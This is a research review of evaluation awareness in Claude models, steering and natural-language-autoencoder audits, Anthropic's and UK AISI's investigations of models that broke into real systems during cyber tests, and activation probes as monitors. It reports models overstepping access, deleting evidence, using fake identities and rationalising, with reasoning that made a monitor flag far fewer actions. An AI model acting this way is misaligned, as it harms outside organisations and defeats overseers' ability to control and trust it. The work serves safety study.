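The main test used 100 synthetic honeypots, scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has a selfish reason to do something wrong. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never took the misaligned action, and in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it might be in a test. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some also led to misaligned actions, although the effect depended heavily on the scenario.

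| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The sabotage result comes from one or a few of 50 trials per direction, so it is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with Sonnet 4, an earlier model, is reassuring. It probably puts Sonnet 4.5 at a slight disadvantage, because any awareness Sonnet 4 had of being tested was not suppressed.

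In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 read company emails showing that it had shared proprietary techniques with students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. It normally refused to delete it. When the auditors suppressed a direction that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so this is some evidence that unverbalised awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal.

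The auditors also suppressed the directions in 50 longer investigations, in which another model invented a scenario and played it out over many turns. Suppressing either of two directions, the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one investigation, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villagers. It normally called this a test and declined to take part, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production. In most of the new failures, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and Anthropic found no sign of it pursuing harmful goals of its own.

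Suppressing almost any of the directions stopped an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests at all. The snapshot's misaligned actions also increased more than the final model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that later training improved behaviour in ways that don't depend on awareness of being tested. But suppression was also more complete in the snapshot, so the final model may have behaved better partly because it was still somewhat aware of being tested.

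### Hidden behaviour or damage from steering

If steering makes misaligned actions more common, the increase may show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, and a model that reasons less carefully could delete a file simply because the tool is available. Anthropic raises this possibility for the case where the steered model deleted evidence. The model did not reason about the deletion in its answer, which is unusual for misaligned actions in unsteered runs of these scenarios.

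To test for damage, the auditors steered with ten SAE features chosen at random, at the same strength as the awareness features. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This is good evidence that steering at that strength does not by itself make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. Random features are a better control than random vectors, which Ong and colleagues found often have very little effect on behaviour. However, the contrast vectors varied in length, so the random features did not necessarily match their strength.

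Discarding garbled transcripts is a weaker check, because it removes incoherent answers but keeps fluent ones from a model that has become slightly worse at weighing consequences. A general knowledge test would not be enough either, since Anthropic's earlier work on social bias found off-target effects at steering strengths that left such scores intact. A more relevant check would be to give the steered model office tasks that are equally long and complicated but contain no temptation, and see whether it still notices warnings and follows restrictions.

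Neither kind of check can rule out that a direction combines awareness with something else. Suppose awareness and ethical caution lie at right angles, and an activation has a readout of 2 on each. An auditor's supposed awareness direction is actually halfway between them, $v = (0.71,\ 0.71)$. Subtracting 2.83 times $v$ gives

$$(2,\ 2) - 2.83\,(0.71,\ 0.71) \approx (0,\ 0)$$

The model stops mentioning tests and starts misbehaving, but a loss of caution could explain all of the misbehaviour. The result would still pass both checks, because a random direction would barely affect either behaviour and the text would remain fluent. Anthropic considers a loss of caution the less likely explanation because its contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to represent ethics, but it can't rule this out.

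Work on other models shows that the worry is realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine ways of building contrast vectors on the open model Kimi-K2.5. Of the four copied from Anthropic's system cards, only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and it changed awareness and harmfulness together. A new "nudge" vector could raise or lower awareness while reducing harm at every strength. An auditor using only the fiction-reality vector might have concluded that awareness was keeping Kimi's behaviour safe, but would have seen no such link using only the nudge vector.

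A direction can affect evaluation awareness even if it doesn't concern testing. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b with directions for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with directions for scheming. So a change in how often a model mentions tests is poor evidence that the auditor has isolated the concept of a test.

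Anthropic's auditors also looked for evidence without steering the model. They ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each of the 100 honeypots and checked whether the four features that had risen during training predicted its behaviour. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones slightly better than chance. So these features probably play some part in ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between runs.

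Researchers can also study a model that they have trained to respond to tests in a particular way. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* did this and split the difference between test and deployment into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing the action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model act more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned them. This shows that unverbalised awareness can change behaviour, but not how often it does so in Claude. Writing about the test also reinforced the change in behaviour, so suppressing such remarks may itself affect what the model does.

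### Capability tests and safety tests

Even a clean awareness direction might combine different beliefs about what a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on prompts from the FORTRESS dataset. Some of the reasoning described the prompt as a test of capability ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions"), and some described it as a test of safety ("the user is testing my boundaries").

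Qwen complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a capability test, depending on how the researchers steered the model. To check whether the framing caused the difference, they inserted a sentence with one framing or the other into the reasoning of runs that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

A single suppression rate is hard to interpret because it combines mentions of different kinds of test. Suppose 40 of 100 answers mention a test, 30 of them a capability test and 10 a safety test. One steering vector removes 20 mentions of capability tests, and another removes 10 mentions of each kind. Both halve the model's verbalised awareness, but the first removes no mentions of safety tests, while the second removes all of them and is more likely to make the model comply with harmful requests.

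Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Gravity7 quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking competition. In one case it reasoned that blackmail was the solution to the puzzle. Suppressing awareness here could improve the model's behaviour and lead the auditor to overrate its safety in artificial situations that it treats as a game. Auditors should measure the test and game framings separately, and build a separate direction for each if they can.

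### Turning activations into text

A contrast vector can only measure a concept that the auditor thought of in advance. Anthropic used a more open-ended tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool in detail. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of English.

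An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's vector and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error between the two, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

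Here AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in this work reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement, with a higher reward for explanations that allow a better reconstruction. That reward doesn't require explanations to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point.

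The explanations still contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source the text did not mention. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the explanations to form hypotheses, then testing them by other means.

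This worked for two faults in Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before the answer began, for example by suggesting that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

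In the other case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool whose result the model had to report. The tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

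To measure awareness, they took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model grade the explanations. They flagged a transcript if any explanation referred to a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$ of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

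The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned a test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the blackmail transcripts, however, the NLA explanations showed less awareness than the written answers did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

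Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering towards awareness raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When Claude rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations, but that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

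*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to output a special marker when it judged a prompt to be a test, but not to mention that judgment in any other way. The marker gave researchers a known answer to compare other tools with. Activation oracles, a related tool in which one model answers questions about another's activations, showed little or no ability to detect this awareness. NLAs write unprompted descriptions instead of answering questions, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a reason to test them on the same kind of model.

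### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

The Opus 4.6 auditors steered the model away from awareness of being tested on nine alignment evaluations, gradually increasing the steering strength to 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model showed almost no awareness on six of the nine, even without steering. On the other three, both written and NLA-measured awareness fell steadily as the strength increased.

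In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three contrast vectors at the same strength, representing recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Behaving differently when observed is a kind of misconduct as well as a kind of awareness, so the third vector seems especially likely to combine the two. The controls were better than those in the Sonnet 4.5 audit because they also tested whether contrast vectors in general cause misbehaviour. The auditors built them in the same way as the other three vectors, but from harmless pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

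Suppressing the three awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in an early version of Mythos Preview. Cooperation with human misuse increased most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

Anthropic also used the verbaliser to estimate how often Claude was aware of being tested. It excluded scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation and examined the token just before each of the model's turns. About 7.6% of turns showed awareness, which the model mostly did not verbalise. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83% showed none. Of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, only seven showed signs of awareness. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbaliser,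 so the estimate depends considerably on the choice of tool.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

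The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, come from a different procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These are percentages of transcripts, so they can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a percentage of turns.

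cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A score of 6 would apply equally to a model that refused to commit fraud because it recognised a test and to one that committed fraud because it took the test for a game. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

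An experiment without steering suggests that awareness of being tested can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a scenario that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers one scenario. Steering damage can't explain it, because the experiment doesn't alter the activations. However, the experiment measures how models respond when they are told about a test, which may differ from how they respond when they work it out themselves.

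---

I left Hua et al. (ICLR 2026) out of this section, although the brief asked for it. According to the research notes, the tool blocked the paper's full text as "not to be used", and I could not tell whether that covers the whole work. If the paper is cleared for use, it belongs under "Hidden behaviour or damage from steering".

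## Finding out why Claude models attacked real systems during tests

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the most serious misbehaviour the company found in Claude in 2026. In July, it disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, tries to explain why the models did this. The investigators had a record of everything the models did and wrote, and could inspect activations and search the training data, but they found no single cause.

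### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

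| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a replica of the internet, until near the end |
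| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, and copied and deleted user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying and failing to end an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

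Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had provisionally named the same two faults in August. It also said that the false statement about internet access may have given the models reason to doubt that the systems they saw were real. "Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" describe behaviour, so they don't identify a neuron, direction or batch of training data for an engineer to change.

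The incidents also changed Anthropic's view of its newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments.

### Reading the written reasoning

The investigators relied mainly on the reasoning the models wrote out between actions. In the Mythos 5 transcript, they found only three cases (about 1%) in which the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet. In 72% of cases it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it ignored the question.

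To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise such evidence, the investigators showed each observation by itself to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the observations to be likely signs of a real system. The investigators ran the same comparison on the part of the research model's transcript where it debated whether the internet was real. The research model had taken 31% of the evidence as a sign that it was real, while a separate copy took 66% that way.

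These gaps show that the context changed how the models interpreted the evidence. That interpretation may still have been reasonable, because the separate copies hadn't been told that there was no internet access. Suppose being told this justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet. After ten independent observations, the odds are $2^{10}$ to 99, or about ten to one, that the internet is real. Still calling it simulated would then go against the evidence. But the observations may not be independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. The research model settled on this explanation, although a replica of the whole internet is very unlikely.

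Mythos 5's written reasoning also made one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterward, less likely to flag its actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcripts included the reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators left only the user's messages, the actions and their results.

### Interrupting the models with questions

The investigators also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a person and sampled the model's answers. At points soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

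The figure later jumped to about 40%, right after the testing software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary. A summary contains no new evidence about the internet, so the answers must have depended partly on how the context was written. They also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, compared with 13% otherwise.

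When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic reasons that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That inference may be too strong, because a model might have no stable estimate of the risk and produce a new one each time it is asked.

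The answers from Opus 4.7 pointed to a different problem. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not cover this. The question was leading, so some of the concessions may show only that the model agreed with the person asking. Anthropic found that, in general, changing a question's wording could change the answer.

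### Rerunning an incident from an edited transcript

To find out what the attacks depended on, the investigators used resampling. They took a transcript up to a chosen action, edited some of the text, and let the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, a Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems, so nothing real was at risk. Another model graded whether the harmful action happened again. The effect of an edit is

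$$\Delta = P(\text{action} \mid \text{edited transcript}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{original transcript})$$

This works like activation patching, except that the investigators change the model's input text instead of its activations, so they don't need to know where the model represents anything. But changing one sentence can affect many things at once, such as the information the model has and how it interprets its instructions.

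The investigators resampled Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package. Adding clearer evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. In one rerun it wrote that the system looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". So its actions here did not depend on its July-style explanation that everything was simulated.

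Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the investigators added an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

The same method gave different results for the other two models that the investigators studied in depth.

| Model and behaviour | Edit | Before | After |
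|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 acts against the real site | Add a record showing that the business is years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 acts against the real site | Add a banner on the site saying that access isn't permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 acts against the real site | Add a message to the model prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model backs off within ten actions | Replace the real company's name with a fictional one | 5.5% | 0% |
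| Research model backs off within ten actions | Begin its reasoning with a statement that the target is real | 5.5% | 100% |

Evidence that it lacked permission had a large effect on Opus 4.7, while more evidence that its target was real had almost none, because the model already described the target as real. A banner on a live website could also make the site seem more real, and the business record controls for this.

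The 5.5% figure suggests that the research model's decision to stop, which had looked reassuring in the original transcript, was lucky. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

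Two further edits suggest remedies. When the investigators gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its original target. They also reran Mythos 5 from near points where it had done harm, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, it never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. Engineers therefore can't rely on a restriction that appears only at the start of a very long task.

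Resampling is better at explaining why an attack continued than why it began. Most of the reruns started from transcripts that already contained many questionable actions by the model, and it may simply have continued in the same way. The edits and invented responses also can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations represented. One was the NLA, which had described Opus 4.6's activations in English. The other, the template lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word in a large body of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the model's state is similar to the one that usually precedes "perhaps", even if the model writes something else.

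The investigators used the template lens to look for words of uncertainty in sentences where Mythos 5 said without hedging that its environment was simulated. These words had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, so about seven in ten of the positions with raised scores would be expected even if the model had no particular doubt about the simulation.

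The NLA gave a somewhat clearer signal. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated environment, 44 (19%) had an NLA explanation that described something as real, although the nearby text contained neither the word "real" nor any doubt about the simulation. But "real" is ambiguous. One explanation described a payment page as real, which could mean that the page was on the live internet or only that it had loaded and worked.

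The investigators also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these answers (4%), at least three of five NLA runs each described rationalisation at ten or more tokens. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that this explanation may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

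The NLA consistently indicated that the research model was rationalising at one point in the transcript, after it had established that its internet access was real but kept finding reasons to continue. The investigators found no sign elsewhere in the model's reasoning of hidden doubts or a hidden belief that the environment was real.

They then asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation. There were no such signs in the answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. That comparison is a sensible control, but it needs many answers to be informative, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 answers would contain no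 such signs about half the time by chance.

Anthropic concludes that the activation evidence only "weakly" suggests that Mythos 5's statements did not fully match its internal state. NLA outputs can include made-up details, and single-word scores are hard to interpret. The investigators also only read the activations in these analyses. To test whether a representation of the real internet that the model had not put into words affected the attacks, they would have had to strengthen or suppress it and rerun the transcript, much as Anthropic's auditors did with awareness of being tested.

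Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience with them, but its explanation depends mostly on resampling. Written reasoning had led the company to an earlier explanation that it withdrew, and the answers changed with the wording of the question. Resampling showed that permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior, while more evidence that the systems were real did not, and that Mythos 5 could acknowledge such evidence and continue. Both main findings would hold without the activation results. Those results added some support that doesn't rely on the model's own account, and they identified a few points in the transcripts that deserve a closer look.

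### Searching for a cause in training

Anthropic next investigated whether the biased reasoning came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It wrote 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times per model. A grader scored every run from 1 to 10, with 10 being the most biased. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.0. Several older models scored higher, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

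They also used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then justified not following it. If training had rewarded this behaviour, it should have become more common over time. In Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. The rate in training was also a poor predictor of behaviour in the scenarios. It was around 2.5% in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, although Opus 4.6 was among the worst models in the scenarios and Mythos 5.1 was the best.

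A narrower search found behaviour closer to that in the incidents. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the websites were simulated. In one case, it paid with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox. Most of these episodes came from a small group of computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and had no legitimate solution. The websites were in fact simulated. Anthropic suggests that training in so many artificial environments may bias models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. But this behaviour also became less common as training went on.

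The strongest evidence about training comes from an experiment with a partly trained version of Mythos 5, which averaged about 5.2 on the 12 scenarios. Continuing with the training that led to the released model lowered the average to about 4.1. A second copy, trained from the same point with more alignment environments, averaged about 2.8. These environments teach a model appropriate limits, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only if it accepts failure.

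Anthropic left some early alignment environments it had prepared for Mythos 5 out of the version it released. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake. The omission helps explain why training didn't remove more of the bias, but it can't explain where the bias came from, because the score was already high before the two versions diverged.

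To test whether faulty training environments could produce this kind of behaviour, Anthropic also trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, that version attacked an outside service in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so. Learning to cheat can therefore lead to such attacks, but this experiment, like steering a healthy model towards a fault, doesn't show that it did so in Mythos 5.

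The investigators found no definitive root cause, though they did find a treatment that reduces the fault in tests. They searched through training episodes, so their result doesn't show whether the tendency is concentrated in one part of the network or spread across many.

### A second incident and two views of the newer models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a separate incident in tests where internet access was deliberately allowed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code. Anthropic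 called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

AISI's researchers also used edited transcripts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replaced the transcript with a summary, as the testing software does on long tasks, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the attack.

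With about four factual clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack cut this to 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, one unambiguous line about the public internet was enough to stop the original plan. That line came right before the model's next decision, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary and became more distant as the model worked. The difference in results is consistent with the momentum effect, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

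Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers have such files too. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably have favoured each conclusion some of the time, so this supports Anthropic's finding that the reasoning was biased. A lack of ability can't easily explain the invalid arguments either, because Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Claude models did.

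Both organisations found that newer Claude models did better in simulated tests, but their figures are far apart.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Malicious code delivered to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's measure is broader because it also counts faking an identity or deceiving someone, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. In this test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. It was simulated, so the test may overstate how often they would attack real systems.

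XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic had already suggested in its September assessment that changes in training were responsible. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs.

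Anthropic's comparison of two copies trained from the same starting point is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It is weaker evidence about real use, because the extra alignment environments could also have taught the model to recognise similar tests. The benchmark experiment described earlier weakly supports Anthropic, because Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, cheated almost as often when it was told about the test, though cheating is different from attacking other people's systems. A more direct test would repeat AISI's scenarios while suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested, with the controls for steering damage from Anthropic's audits.

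## Monitors that read a deployed model's activations

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's attacks, but a company can watch for a fault without knowing what causes it. A second language model can check everything that users and the first model write. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this can double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe costs far less because it uses activations that the first model already computes.

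### Why detection is easier than repair

As described earlier, a linear probe computes a probability from a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation vector $x$:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose that 1,000 coordinates each correlate weakly with whether a request is harmful. Each averages 0 on harmless requests and 0.1 on harmful ones, but varies independently from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses only one coordinate will be wrong about 48% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

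Now suppose every coordinate has a weight of 0.1 and $b$ is −5. For an average harmful request, the coordinates sum to 100, so $w \cdot x + b = 5$ and $p$ is 0.993. For an average harmless one, $w \cdot x + b = -5$ and $p$ is 0.007. The random variation largely cancels in the sum, so the probe is wrong less than 6% of the time.

If the model itself relied on this sum, an engineer who zeroed one coordinate would lower it by only 0.1 out of 100. Zeroing all 1,000 would destroy whatever else they carry. The probe reads all of them without changing them, so it has no off-target effects on the model's computation. Backup paths also matter less for a probe, because it needs only one place where the information is present, while a repair has to deal with every path that sustains a behaviour. Overlapping directions can still cause false alarms, because a related but harmless concept may raise the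 probe's score.

### Directions that predict a behaviour without causing it

A probe is trained only to predict a behaviour, so its direction may track something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it. Suppose two coordinates are each higher by 1 when a model is about to give a bad answer. The first causes the bad answer and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1. The second is a by-product that later layers ignore, and its standard deviation is 0.5. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its shift divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 4. If an engineer then steers by subtracting a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction, the first coordinate falls by only 0.24. This may be one reason linear probes were among the best detectors in AxBench but among the worst directions for steering.

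A learned feature can also be active without affecting the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model read "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature fed into later features for writing colour codes in web pages, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the colour code for green.

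The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one could change the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the score of 0.457 suggests that knowing when a feature is active is little help in working out what it does.

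Only one of several features related to desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone when researchers amplified it. The others seemed to concern talking about desperation rather than acting on it. A monitor built on one of these other features might flag a novelist's conversation about desperation and miss blackmail.

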